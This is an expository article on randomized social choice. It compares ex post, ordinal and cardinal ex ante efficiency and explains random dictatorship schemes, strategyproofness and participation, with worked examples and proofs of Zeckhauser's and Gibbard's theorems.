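# Ex post and ex ante efficiency in randomized social choice, and what the difference does to voters' incentives

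## Two ways to judge a lottery over alternatives

Randomized social choice is the part of economic theory that studies voting rules that use the ballots to give each option a chance of winning, then pick the winner by a random draw. The economist Richard Zeckhauser started the field in 1969, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved its best-known theorem in 1977. Much of the work since then concerns two goals that are hard to satisfy together. The group should not end up with a result that everyone would exchange for another, and no voter should have a reason to lie on the ballot or stay at home.

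A lottery can be efficient when judged after the draw (ex post) but inefficient when judged before it (ex ante). Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, gave the example of two cautious people who have $10,000 each and are forced to bet it all on a coin toss. Afterwards, one has $20,000 and the other has nothing. This result is efficient ex post because no change could help the loser without hurting the winner, but the bet is inefficient ex ante because both would rather have kept their savings. A lottery over the options in an election can also be efficient ex post but inefficient ex ante.

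### Why groups draw lots

The simplest case for randomizing involves two voters and two options. One voter prefers a and the other prefers b. Suppose a deterministic rule picks a, and the voters then exchange ballots. A rule that ignores the names of the voters (anonymity) must pick a again, since the two ballots are the same. But exchanging the ballots has the same effect as exchanging the labels a and b, so a rule that ignores the names of the options (neutrality) must now pick b. No deterministic rule can therefore be both anonymous and neutral, but a rule that picks a or b with equal probability is both.

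Brandt (2017) starts from this case in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of the field, and adds that familiar rules such as plurality voting are deterministic only when there is no tie, since ties are usually broken by lot. Ancient Athens selected officials by lot. Brandt expects a lottery to be controversial for choosing a political leader, but not for choosing a restaurant or the music at a party. The probabilities can also represent shares of something divisible, such as a budget split two thirds to one third between two projects. The mathematics is then much the same, although nothing is chosen at random.

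### The test after the draw

The standard vocabulary comes from Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). The alternatives are a finite list of options, from which the group must choose exactly one. A lottery p gives each alternative x a probability p(x), and the probabilities add up to one. Each ballot ranks the alternatives, and a decision scheme is a function that assigns a lottery to every possible set of ballots. Gibbard did not allow ties on ballots, but many later writers do, and ties matter a great deal.

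An alternative y Pareto dominates an alternative x if every voter finds y at least as good as x and at least one voter strictly prefers y. An alternative is Pareto optimal if nothing dominates it. A lottery is ex post efficient if every alternative with positive probability is Pareto optimal:

p(x) > 0 only if x is Pareto optimal.

A lottery is ex post efficient if every alternative it might select is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other alternative would help one voter and hurt none. The sizes of the probabilities don't matter, so if five alternatives are Pareto optimal, every lottery over those five is ex post efficient.

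### The test before the draw

A voter's ranking of the alternatives does not always determine which of two lotteries the voter prefers. A voter who ranks a first, b second and c third may prefer b for certain to a coin toss between a and c, or may prefer the coin toss. Economists usually assume that each voter has a utility function, which assigns a number to each alternative, and prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The ballots show only the order of these numbers.

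Some comparisons nevertheless hold whatever the numbers are. A lottery p stochastically dominates a lottery q for a voter if, whichever alternative x we take as a cut-off, replacing q with p does not lower the voter's chance of getting x or something she likes at least as much. In symbols, for every x,

Σ p(y) ≥ Σ q(y),

where both sums run over all the alternatives y that the voter finds at least as good as x. For a voter who ranks a, b, c, the lottery "two thirds a, one third c" stochastically dominates an even draw among all three. Against b for certain it neither dominates nor loses.

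Stochastic dominance is equivalent to having at least as much expected utility for every utility function that fits the ranking. To see why, take a voter with strictly falling utilities u₁ > u₂ > … > uₘ for her first, second and further choices, and write Pₖ for the probability that the lottery yields one of her top k. Her expected utility is then

uₘ + (u₁ − u₂)P₁ + (u₂ − u₃)P₂ + … + (uₘ₋₁ − uₘ)Pₘ₋₁.

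Every bracket is positive, so a lottery with higher or equal values of every Pₖ gives at least as much expected utility. But if even one Pₖ is lower, a voter whose utility drops steeply right after her k-th choice, and hardly at all elsewhere, would prefer the other lottery.

A lottery is ordinally ex ante efficient if no other lottery stochastically dominates it for all voters and is strictly better for at least one. Many researchers call this property SD-efficiency or ordinal efficiency.

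Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice*, illustrate the difference between the two tests with four voters and four alternatives. The rankings are a, c, b, d for voter 1; b, d, a, c for voter 2; a, d, b, c for voter 3; and b, c, a, d for voter 4. No alternative dominates another. Only voter 4 prefers c to a, only voter 1 prefers c to b, only voter 2 prefers d to a, and only voter 3 prefers d to b. The voters split evenly between a and b, and between c and d. The uniform lottery, which gives each alternative a probability of one quarter, is therefore ex post efficient.

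The table below compares the uniform lottery with "half a, half b". In each cell, the first number is the probability under the uniform lottery and the second is the probability under "half a, half b".

| Voter | Ranking | First choice | First or second | First, second or third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b, d | a: 1/4, 1/2 | a or c: 1/2, 1/2 | a, c or b: 3/4, 1 |
| 2 | b, d, a, c | b: 1/4, 1/2 | b or d: 1/2, 1/2 | b, d or a: 3/4, 1 |
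| 3 | a, d, b, c | a: 1/4, 1/2 | a or d: 1/2, 1/2 | a, d or b: 3/4, 1 |
| 4 | b, c, a, d | b: 1/4, 1/2 | b or c: 1/2, 1/2 | b, c or a: 3/4, 1 |

For every voter, the second number is larger in two of the comparisons and never smaller. All four voters therefore gain, whatever their utilities. By the formula above, the gain is (u₁ − u₂)/4 + (u₃ − u₄)/4, which is always positive. Every voter ranks a and b first and third, in some order, and c and d second and fourth. Shifting probability from c and d to a and b therefore moves it up one place in each voter's ranking. Shifting it to a alone or b alone would not benefit everyone. Voter 4 prefers c to a, but she prefers b to both, so an equal mixture of a and b compensates her for a replacing c.

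A well-meant compromise can produce a lottery that is ex post but not ex ante efficient. In the same example, choosing c for certain passes both tests, as does choosing d for certain. But if one camp wants c, another wants d, and they agree to toss a coin, each voter has an equal chance of getting her second or fourth choice. A coin toss between a and b would have given her an equal chance of her first or third. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, point to such compromises as a natural source of the problem. They also give an example with three voters and six Pareto optimal alternatives, in which one lottery gives every voter an equal chance of her second, fourth or sixth choice, while another gives every voter an equal chance of her first, third or fifth. Research that began in 2001 addresses exactly when the two tests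 agree.

Every ordinally ex ante efficient lottery is also ex post efficient, but the converse does not hold. To prove the implication, suppose a lottery gives positive probability to x although y Pareto dominates x. Moving that probability from x to y lowers none of the voters' cumulative probabilities and raises at least one for any voter who strictly prefers y to x, so the original lottery was not ordinally ex ante efficient.

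### Three meanings of "ex ante"

Writers on this subject have used "ex ante efficient" in three senses, and a theorem that holds for one can be false for another.

The ordinal sense is the one just defined. Postlewaite and Schmeidler's *Strategic behaviour and a notion of ex ante efficiency in a voting model* (1986) already linked the term "ex ante efficiency" with stochastic dominance, and Echenique and colleagues use it the same way.

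Zeckhauser and Gibbard meant something stronger. In their cardinal sense, one judges a lottery by the voters' actual utilities: it is cardinally ex ante efficient if no other lottery gives every voter at least as much expected utility and one voter more. (Gibbard's own version is slightly more lenient. He counted a lottery as inefficient only if some other lottery is strictly better for everybody.)

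An example from Zeckhauser, with the alternatives relabelled, shows how the two senses of efficiency differ. Voter 1 ranks a, c, b and voter 2 ranks b, c, a. Each assigns utility 1 to her favourite, 0.9 to c and 0 to her last choice. An even draw between a and b gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, while choosing c for certain gives each 0.9, so the draw is inefficient by the cardinal test.

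The draw is efficient by the ordinal test. Choosing c raises each voter's chance of getting at least her second choice from one half to one, but it lowers her chance of getting her first choice from one half to zero, so c does not stochastically dominate the draw. No other lottery does either. A dominating lottery would have to give a probability of at least one half to a for voter 1's sake and to b for voter 2's, and only the draw does both.

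The draw is inefficient because both voters value c at 0.9, but their ballots don't show this. Zeckhauser observed that if both had valued c at 0.10, with the same rankings, the draw would have been efficient even when judged by their utilities. A scheme that uses only rankings must return the same lottery in both cases. To guarantee efficiency, it must choose a lottery that is efficient for every set of utilities consistent with the ballots. Gibbard required this of a cardinally ex ante efficient decision scheme. For these two ballots, only a for certain and b for certain qualify. Any mixture of a and b fails when both voters value c at 0.9, and any lottery that gives c a chance fails when both value it at 0.10, because they would prefer to split that chance evenly between a and b.

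A lottery p that passes the cardinal test also passes the ordinal one. If another lottery stochastically dominates p for every voter, strictly for at least one, it also gives no voter less expected utility and at least one voter more, whatever their actual utilities are. For the related problem of assigning objects by lottery, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) state in *A new solution to the random assignment problem* that ex ante efficiency (they mean the cardinal kind) implies ordinal efficiency, which implies ex post efficiency.

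The third sense applies even earlier, before the voters learn their own preferences. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) introduced it in a comparison of six concepts of efficiency. These differ in when one evaluates people's welfare and in whether one considers that people may need a reason to reveal what they know. At the earliest stage there is no single lottery to judge yet, so one judges the whole rule by what each person can expect from it on average, over all the preferences she and the others might have.

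*Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) applies this idea to a couple choosing a restaurant. One partner ranks Italian first, English second and Chinese third, and the other has the opposite ranking. Each partner's value for the compromise, English, is a random number that only that partner observes. If both partners count equally, a rule that is efficient in this sense picks the compromise whenever the two values add up to more than 1 and never when they add up to less.

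This is stricter than the cardinal test. Suppose the two voters above both value c at 0.9 or both value it at 0.1, with equal chances. A rule that picks a in the first case and b in the second passes the cardinal test in either case, since one voter gets her favourite and any change would hurt her. It gives each voter 0.5 on average. A rule that picks c in the first case and tosses a coin between a and b in the second gives each voter 0.7 on average. The first rule does worse because it leaves voter 2 with her worst alternative in the first case, when c would have given both voters 0.9, and leaves voter 1 with her worst in the second. The cardinal test misses this loss because it is applied to each case separately.

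### Two dictatorships by lot

The even draw that looked poor at 0.9 is the result of random dictatorship, the most studied decision scheme. In Zeckhauser's description, everyone writes a name on a ballot, the ballots go into a revolving drum, and the name on the one ballot drawn wins. If every ballot is equally likely to be drawn, the scheme is the uniform random dictatorship. It is anonymous and neutral, and an alternative that k of n voters put first wins with probability k/n. A scheme in which some ballots are more likely to be drawn than others is still a random dictatorship.

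In the four-voter example, two ballots have a on top and two have b, so the uniform random dictatorship returns half a, half b, the better of the two lotteries in the table. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) note in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that every lottery over alternatives that are each some voter's unique favourite is ordinally ex ante efficient. As with the even draw between a and b, a dominating lottery would have to give each of these favourites at least its old probability, and since the old probabilities already add up to one, it would have to be the same lottery. When no ballot contains a tie, random dictatorship therefore passes the ordinal test as well as the ex post test, and fails only the cardinal test.

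If the drawn voter has several favourites, picking one of them at random can violate even ex post efficiency. Suppose voter 1 is indifferent between a and c, and voter 2 prefers a to c. Then a dominates c, yet c wins with probability one quarter, because voter 1's ballot is drawn half the time and the tie-break then selects c half the time.

Random serial dictatorship repairs this by consulting the other voters. The procedure has three steps:

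1. Put the voters in a random order, with all orders equally likely.
2. Let the first voter keep only her favourites, let the second keep only her favourites among those, and continue down the order.
3. If several alternatives remain at the end, every voter is indifferent among them, and an even draw decides.

If no voter's preferences contain ties, the first voter determines the winner, and the scheme coincides with random dictatorship. The scheme remains ex post efficient when there are ties. If y dominates x, then y survives every step that x survives, and a voter who strictly prefers y eliminates x if it is still available, so x cannot win.

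Random serial dictatorship can fail the ordinal test when voters have ties, as a variant of the four-voter example from Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong shows. Voter 1 now ties a and c at the top, voter 2 ties b and d, and the rest stays as it was. If voter 1 comes first, a and c remain; if voter 4 comes next, she prefers c, and c wins. This happens with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. In the same way, d wins if voter 2 comes first and voter 3 second. The full lottery is 5/12 for a, 5/12 for b and 1/12 each for c and d. All four alternatives are Pareto optimal, so the lottery is ex post efficient, but half a, half b is again better for every voter. Anyone can run the procedure with slips of paper, but Brandt reports that computing the exact probabilities is intractable in general.

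### Honest ballots and turning up

These schemes are attractive because of the incentives they create. Under plurality voting, a supporter of a hopeless candidate may do better by voting for her second choice, but under random dictatorship she gains nothing by doing so. Zeckhauser calculated the effect of such a switch. If one of n voters changes her ballot from a to b, the probability of a falls by 1/n, the probability of b rises by 1/n, and the other probabilities stay the same. Her expected utility changes by (u(b) − u(a))/n, which is negative if a is her favourite.

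A decision scheme is strategyproof if an honest ballot gives a voter at least as much expected utility as any other ballot, for every utility function that fits her ranking and whatever the other voters do. Equivalently, the lottery she gets from an honest ballot stochastically dominates every lottery she could get from another ballot. Both dictatorship rules satisfy this strong requirement, which is due to Gibbard. He proved that, with at least three alternatives and no ties in voters' rankings, random dictatorships are the only schemes that are both strategyproof and ex post efficient.

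A scheme is weakly strategyproof if no voter can obtain, by lying, a lottery that strictly stochastically dominates the one she gets from an honest ballot. Brandt credits Postlewaite and Schmeidler with first using this notion and Bogomolnaia and Moulin with popularizing it. It differs from strategyproofness when stochastic dominance cannot rank the two lotteries. Suppose a voter ranks a, c, b, an honest ballot gives her c for certain, and a lie would give her a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. If her utility is 1 for a and 0 for b, lying raises her expected utility when she values c at less than 2/3 and lowers it when she values c at more. Strategyproofness rules out such a scheme because some voters with this ranking would gain by lying, but weak strategyproofness permits it because not all of them would.

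It is debatable which version is more sensible. Brandt objects that a scheme can fail the strong version because of contrived and very unlikely utility functions. The weak version is too lenient, since it leaves many real voters able to gain by lying. Lederer (2025) studies an intermediate condition that rules out profitable lies only for voters whose utility functions belong to a chosen set. The names can be confusing, because several papers by Brandt and his co-authors use "SD-strategyproofness" for the weak version and "strong SD-strategyproofness" for Gibbard's.

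A voter can also manipulate an election by abstaining. Under some deterministic rules, by voting, a group of voters can cause the candidate they like least to win, which Fishburn and Brams named the no-show paradox. A decision scheme satisfies participation if abstaining never gives a voter a lottery that, by her preferences, strictly stochastically dominates the one she gets by voting. There are also stronger versions of this property. Participation and strategyproofness are logically independent. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, who introduced participation to the study of randomized rules, suggest that abstention may be a more serious threat than lying about preferences. A successful lie can be hard to find, whereas a voter considering abstention only needs to work out the result without her ballot. Many people who would be ashamed to lie about their preferences also see nothing wrong with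 staying at home.

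## 1969 to 1977: honest voting allows random dictators or a single dictator

The study of randomized voting began when Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, asked what happens under majority rule if lotteries over the alternatives can compete for votes alongside the alternatives themselves.

He imagined a club whose 101 members must choose one entertainment for everybody. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet, and one loves musical comedy. Each group of fifty likes the musical only slightly more than the other group's favorite. The musical still wins a majority vote against either alternative, because the ballet fans support it against football and the football fans against ballet. A coin toss between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 votes to 1.

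But the coin toss can also lose. Suppose the lover of musicals prefers football to ballet. Anyone with that preference also prefers football to a coin toss between the two, so football beats the coin toss by 51 votes to 50. The musical beats football, football beats the coin toss, and the coin toss beats the musical. Zeckhauser argued more generally that no lottery wins a majority against every alternative and every other lottery.

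Unless a majority puts it first, an alternative can remain unbeaten by any lottery only if enough voters dislike risk. Suppose three voters favour the left alternative, the right alternative and a compromise respectively, and each voter's utilities run from 0 for a last choice to 100 for a first. No lottery on the two extremes beats the compromise if the left and right voters' utilities for it add up to more than 100. If the left voter values the compromise at 70, she will give it up only for at least a 70% chance of her favourite. If the right voter values it at 40, she needs at least a 40% chance of hers, and no lottery can offer both. A ranking does not show these utilities, and voters may have reasons to misreport them.

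### Can a vote work like a market?

According to economic theory, people in a competitive market look after their own interests, nobody gains by hiding her tastes, and the result is Pareto optimal. In a 1973 paper, Zeckhauser asked whether a voting system could achieve the same. He judged lotteries by the cardinal test, using the voters' actual utilities.

Zeckhauser started with ballots that name only a favourite. Suppose that when a voter switches her ballot from A to B, the chance of a third candidate C falls. If she detests C and barely prefers A to B, she will vote for B. To keep voters honest, a system must therefore leave C's chance unchanged, so that the switch only moves a fixed amount of probability from A to B. Random dictatorship has this property. So does a variant in which each voter puts several slips into the draw, with the most for her first choice, fewer for her second and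 fewer still for her third. Zeckhauser concluded that only variants of random dictatorship get voters to reveal their rankings honestly. With two voters, however, such schemes can miss a compromise that both value at 0.9, so he turned to ballots on which voters report their utilities.

A system can induce a voter to report her utilities honestly, as one of his examples shows. A single voter values her first choice at 1, her last at 0 and the middle one at y. She reports some number z for the middle one, and the system assigns these probabilities:

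- first choice: 0.6 − 0.05z²
- middle choice: 0.25 + 0.1z
- last choice: 0.15 − 0.1z + 0.05z²

Her expected utility is 0.6 − 0.05z² + y(0.25 + 0.1z), which is highest at z = y, so she reports the truth. But the system is inefficient, because her last choice always has at least a 10% chance of winning, and with one voter the only efficient lottery picks her favourite for certain. This inefficiency is unavoidable, because to keep her honest the system must take y units of probability from her first choice for each unit it adds to the middle one. Since y is less than 1, the rest must come from her last choice, which must therefore start with some probability.

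Zeckhauser combined this observation with two others to prove Theorem V, his main result. The argument needs only two voters and three alternatives. Suppose voter 1 values a at 1 and b at 0, voter 2 values b at 1 and a at 0, and c is the compromise. Suppose also that voter 2 values c at 0.35, and that voter 1 casts the same ballot whether she values c at 0.6 or 0.7. If she values it at 0.6, the voters' values for c total 0.95, less than the total of 1 for a or b, and no efficient lottery gives c a chance. If she values it at 0.7, the total for c is 1.05, and no efficient lottery gives both a and b a chance. The only lotteries that are efficient in both cases choose a for certain or b for certain, and each gives one voter her favourite and the other her last choice. To avoid such outcomes and still guarantee efficiency, a system must elicit the voters' exact utilities. But a system that does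 so gives all three alternatives a positive chance, and with two voters such a lottery is inefficient unless the utilities happen to lie on a straight line.

Theorem V states that no system based on self-interested voting can guarantee an outcome that is both Pareto optimal and non-dictatorial. "Non-dictatorial" has an unusually strong meaning here. Dictatorship is normally a property of a voting rule, under which one voter gets her way whatever the others want, but Zeckhauser applied the term to single outcomes. He called an outcome dictatorial if it is Pareto optimal for one group of voters and "Pareto-terrible" for all the others. An outcome is Pareto-terrible for a single voter if it is her last choice, and for a larger group if all its members would prefer some other outcome and no change would hurt one member without helping another.

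By this definition, a majority vote between two options has a dictatorial outcome whenever the voters disagree, since the minority gets the worse of the two. Zeckhauser accepted that such an outcome may be fine in a single election. He ruled it out because, he argued, all of a society's decisions can be treated as one grand choice, and nobody should get the worst of everything. The definition makes his theorem weaker than it sounds, because a system can produce dictatorial outcomes without having anything like a dictator.

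The proof was also a sketch. Zeckhauser called his analysis "largely nonmathematical" and invited other theorists to make it more rigorous. The step about learning exact utilities assumes that voters cannot adjust their ballots precisely to each other's, or that they will sometimes hide their utilities even when it matters. He believed this assumption was unnecessary but had found no convincing proof. The economist Thomas Schelling raised a different objection, writing to him that "Pareto optimality is not like virginity or justice". Schelling had little interest in small departures from it and cared about how much better off people could be. His objection applies equally to every later theorem that treats efficiency as something a rule either has or lacks.

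### Gibbard's three schemes

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that if a deterministic rule uses rankings and can elect at least three alternatives, then either some voter can sometimes gain by lying, or one fixed voter always gets her favourite among the possible winners. Mark Satterthwaite proved the same theorem independently. It does not cover rules that allow tied outcomes. Gibbard argued that one cannot study the incentives under such a rule without knowing how it breaks ties, and that if it breaks them by lot, its real outcomes are lotteries.

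His 1977 paper is about these lotteries. Gibbard opens with three strategyproof schemes, which he calls unattractive:

1. Draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice.
2. Draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them, using the ballots already collected.
3. Flip a coin to decide between the first scheme and the second.

Under the second scheme, a false ballot can only hurt the voter. It can change the outcome only if she has reversed the order of the two drawn alternatives, and then only by replacing the one she prefers with the other. The third scheme is strategyproof because an honest ballot is best whichever way the coin lands. The second scheme refutes Zeckhauser's conclusion about variants of random dictatorship, at least if a variant means a drum with several slips per voter.

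The second scheme is not even ex post efficient. If all voters rank a first, b second and c third, b still wins whenever the draw produces b and c, which happens one time in three.

### One voter or two alternatives

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof decision scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each unilateral or duple. He called a scheme unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the result, and duple if only two fixed alternatives can ever win. A dictatorship is unilateral, and so is a scheme that elects voter 1's first choice with probability 2/3 and her second with probability 1/3. A majority vote between x and y that ignores the rest of the ballot is duple. A probability mixture picks one of several schemes at random, with fixed probabilities, and applies it. The theorem holds for ballots without ties, and it does not require the scheme to be efficient or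 fair.

Not every such mixture is strategyproof. A unilateral scheme that always elects voter 1's second choice gives her a reason to lie, and a duple scheme that elects whichever of x and y has fewer supporters gives everyone a reason to lie. Gibbard added two conditions to make the theorem exact.

A scheme is nonperverse if moving an alternative up one place on a ballot never lowers its probability. The "second choice" scheme violates this, because when voter 1 moves her second choice to the top, its probability falls from one to zero.

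A scheme is localized if, for every k, a voter cannot change the total probability of her top k alternatives by reordering them among themselves or by reordering the rest. It follows that when she swaps two neighbouring alternatives on her ballot, no other alternative's probability changes. Plurality voting is not localized, because a voter who swaps a hopeless favourite with her second choice may take the victory away from a third candidate.

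Under the full theorem, a scheme is strategyproof if and only if it is a probability mixture of schemes that are each localized, nonperverse and either unilateral or duple.

Gibbard first showed that a scheme is strategyproof exactly when it is localized and nonperverse. If a scheme is not localized, some voter can raise the total probability of her top set X by submitting another ballot that also has X on top. She gains by doing so if her utility is close to 1 for everything in X and close to 0 for everything else. If a scheme is localized but perverse, some voter can lower the probability of an alternative y by swapping it with x, the alternative just above it on her ballot. The lost probability must go to x, which she prefers, so she gains from the swap.

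Now suppose that the scheme satisfies both conditions. A voter can turn her honest ballot into any false one by swapping neighbouring alternatives, first moving the false first choice to the top, then the false second choice to second place, and so on. Each swap lifts an alternative y over an alternative x that she truly prefers. By the two conditions, the swap either changes nothing or moves probability from x to y, so neither a single swap nor the whole series can help her.

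The proof that such schemes are mixtures takes more work. Suppose voter k swaps x and y. The amount of probability this moves does not change if another voter j swaps a different pair of alternatives. At least one of x and y is not in j's pair, and by the localized condition, j's swap leaves that alternative's probability unchanged, both before and after k's swap. The amount can therefore depend only on k's own ballot and on which of the other voters prefer x to y. Gibbard showed that it is the sum of two terms, one for each of these influences. He built the unilateral schemes from the first term and the duple schemes from the second.

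Some schemes can be described as either a mixture of unilateral schemes or a mixture of duple schemes. One such scheme draws two alternatives and one ballot at random, and elects whichever of the two is ranked higher on that ballot. If the ballot is drawn first, this is a mixture of unilateral schemes, and with three alternatives the ballot's first choice wins with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 1/3. If the two alternatives are drawn first, it is a mixture of duple schemes. The scheme is a randomized version of Borda's rule, which scores an alternative by counting how many others each voter ranks below it. Each alternative's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda score. Brandt lists this scheme as strategyproof but not ex post efficient.

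The theorem also gives a new proof of the 1973 result. If a scheme never randomizes, every scheme in its mixture must elect the same winner it does, so the scheme itself is either unilateral or duple.

### Ex post efficiency leaves only random dictatorships

The first corollary, which Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, adds the requirement of ex post efficiency. If there are at least three alternatives and no ballot contains a tie, every strategyproof and ex post efficient scheme is a random dictatorship, meaning a probability mixture of dictatorships.

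To prove it, we write the scheme as a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. None of the schemes in the mixture can be duple. A scheme that could elect only x or y would elect one of them even when everyone ranks some third alternative z above both, but ex post efficiency requires that x and y have no chance on such ballots.

Every scheme in the mixture is therefore unilateral. Suppose one of them depends only on voter k's ballot and can elect y when k prefers x. The other ballots don't affect this scheme, so y can still win when all the other voters also prefer x to y. But x then Pareto dominates y, which contradicts ex post efficiency. The scheme must therefore always elect k's first choice, which makes k its dictator.

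The corollary holds only when there are at least three alternatives. With two, majority voting is strategyproof and ex post efficient, and a random draw is needed only to break a tie.

Unanimity is enough for this result, and it is a weaker assumption than ex post efficiency. A scheme is unanimous if an alternative that every voter puts first is certain to win. This rules out duple schemes, since everyone might put a third alternative first. Each unilateral scheme must also elect its voter's first choice, because that choice must win when the other voters agree with her, and their ballots don't affect the outcome. Researchers often use Gibbard's theorem in this form. For example, *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) concerns rules that assign probabilities to sets of alternatives. Its proof first shows that a unanimous and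 strategyproof rule gives positive probability only to sets with one member, and then applies Gibbard's theorem.

If the scheme must also be anonymous, every voter must have the same chance of being the dictator, which leaves only the uniform random dictatorship.

### Cardinal efficiency leaves a single dictator

The second corollary replaces ex post efficiency with cardinal ex ante efficiency. If there are at least three alternatives, every strategyproof scheme that satisfies this condition is dictatorial. One fixed voter always gets her first choice, and the scheme uses no randomness.

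Gibbard's condition covers every set of utilities that fits the ballots, not only the voters' actual utilities. A scheme fails if another lottery would give every voter strictly more expected utility under even one such set.

The proof builds on the first corollary. This condition implies ex post efficiency, as the ordinal test does, so the scheme must be a random dictatorship.

Suppose that an ex ante efficient random dictatorship is not an ordinary dictatorship. Some voter k then has a chance t of being drawn, with t strictly between 0 and 1, and the other voters share the remaining chance 1 − t. Let k rank a first, c second and b third, let everyone else rank b first, c second and a third, and put any other alternatives below these. Every voter values her first choice at 1, her third at 0, and c at some number u that is less than 1 but greater than both t and 1 − t. The scheme elects a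 with probability t and b with probability 1 − t, so voter k's expected utility is t and everyone else's is 1 − t. Electing c for certain would give every voter u, which is greater than either. The scheme is therefore not ex ante efficient, which contradicts the assumption.

For example, with ten voters, each equally likely to be drawn, the lone supporter of a expects 0.1 and the nine supporters of b expect 0.9 each. If all ten value c at 0.95, they would all prefer c to the draw.

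An ordinary dictatorship passes the test, because the dictator is certain to get her unique first choice and any other lottery would make her worse off. Plurality voting with a fixed order for breaking ties also passes, even though it has no dictator. The winner is always some voter's first choice, so any other lottery would make that voter worse off. But plurality voting is not strategyproof, and the corollary shows that every strategyproof scheme that passes the test has a dictator.

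The test is nevertheless very demanding even when everyone is honest. If two voters rank a, c, b and b, c, a, only choosing a for certain or choosing b for certain passes the test, as in the 0.9 example. A scheme that is both anonymous and neutral must give a and b equal chances here, so it fails. The loss of fairness in the second corollary therefore comes partly from requiring a scheme to guarantee cardinal efficiency using only rankings, and not just from requiring honesty.

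Gibbard pointed out that his result and Zeckhauser's are logically independent. Zeckhauser's theorem covers all kinds of ballots, including those that report utilities, but it excludes many outcomes that most people would not call dictatorial. Gibbard's theorem covers only rankings, but it uses the ordinary meaning of "dictator". Aanund Hylland later proved a theorem about random dictatorship for ballots that report utilities.

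### Why random dictatorship passes the ordinal test

Many later papers describe random dictatorship as ex ante efficient. The term there refers to ordinal ex ante efficiency, which random dictatorship satisfies when no ballot contains a tie, so the description does not contradict the second corollary.

In the short proof by Echenique and colleagues, any lottery other than the random dictator's gives some voter's first choice a smaller chance, so it cannot stochastically dominate the random dictator's lottery for that voter. The proof still holds if voters rank some options below their first choice as tied.

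A lottery fails the ordinal test only if another lottery is at least as good for everyone at all utilities that fit the ballots. It fails Gibbard's test if another lottery is better for everyone at just one set of such utilities. In the example with ten voters, all ten prefer c for certain to the draw if everyone values c at 0.95, but they prefer the draw if everyone values c at 0.05. The draw therefore passes the ordinal test and fails Gibbard's.

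Ordinal ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency, so by the first corollary, every strategyproof scheme that is ordinally ex ante efficient is a random dictatorship. Every random dictatorship is also ordinally ex ante efficient. Therefore, when there are at least three alternatives and no ties, a strategyproof scheme is ex post efficient if and only if it is ordinally ex ante efficient.

Random dictatorship can be inefficient, however, if voters judge lotteries by pairwise comparison. Such a voter prefers lottery p to lottery q if, when one alternative is drawn independently from each, p is more likely to give the better one. Suppose three voters have different first choices a, b and c, and all rank d second. The uniform random dictatorship gives a, b and c a chance of 1/3 each. For each voter, d is better than the alternative drawn with probability 2/3 and worse with probability 1/3,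 so all three prefer getting d for certain. Brandt uses this inefficiency to show that strategyproofness is incompatible with efficiency based on pairwise comparison, even without ties.

### Ballots with ties

Gibbard's main theorem fails if voters can express indifference. His counterexample is a serial dictatorship, in which one fixed voter, the dictator, always gets one of her favourite alternatives. If she has several, a second voter, whom Gibbard calls the "prime henchman", gets his favourite among them, and a fixed list settles any remaining ties. Nobody can gain by lying. The dictator already gets one of her favourites, the henchman can only influence the choice among those favourites and already gets the one he likes best, and nobody else has any influence.

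With at least three alternatives, this scheme is not a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. If the mixture included a duple scheme, there would be a positive chance that one of two fixed alternatives won, whatever the ballots. But neither can win if the dictator prefers a third alternative to both. Every scheme in the mixture would therefore be unilateral, and each would have to depend on the dictator's ballot alone, since otherwise she might not get one of her favourites. The henchman's ballot would then never matter, but it does when the dictator is indifferent.

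If a scheme that allows ties is strategyproof, the theorem still implies that it coincides with a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes on all sets of ballots without ties. Gibbard thought this was bad enough, because it means the scheme would make an unacceptable choice in a large class of cases.

The second corollary also holds with ties. By the version without ties, some voter k is a dictator whenever no ballot contains a tie. Suppose that with ties she sometimes fails to get any of her favourites. Let x be one of these favourites, and suppose she submits a tie-free ballot with x alone on top. This cannot make x certain to win, or she would have gained by lying. Now suppose the other voters switch, one at a time, to tie-free ballots that rank x last. Once they have all switched, no ties remain, so k is the dictator and x is certain to win. One of these switches must therefore have made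 x certain to win. If that voter's new ballot is honest, she would do better to submit her old one, so the scheme is not strategyproof.

When voters can rank options as tied, the strategyproof schemes that are ex post efficient are no longer the same as those that are ordinally efficient. Later research found that ordinal efficiency and strategyproofness are hard to combine in a fair scheme.

### Grossly defective or fair?

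Gibbard judged any mixture of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". Such a mixture in effect picks a ballot or a pair of alternatives by chance, then ignores the other ballots or the other alternatives. He had hoped for schemes that use the ballots to identify the best alternatives in some reasonable way and use chance only to break ties, but his theorem rules these out except in special cases.

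Forty years later, Brandt found the result "much more positive" than its deterministic counterpart. An ordinary dictatorship ignores everyone but one voter, whereas uniform random dictatorship gives every voter the same chance of deciding. Researchers who study how to assign objects to people use closely related schemes for their fairness. Uniform random dictatorship also benefits minorities. If two voters prefer a to b and one prefers b to a, majority rule always chooses a, but uniform random dictatorship chooses b with probability 1/3.

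This protection can lower voters' average probability of getting the alternative they prefer, which in the same example is 2/3 under majority rule but only 5/9 under random dictatorship. The draw can also produce a winner that most voters oppose. If 99 of 100 voters want a, and the other voter wants an alternative that they all rank last, she still has a 1% chance of getting it. Brandt warns that such outcomes may provoke resistance.

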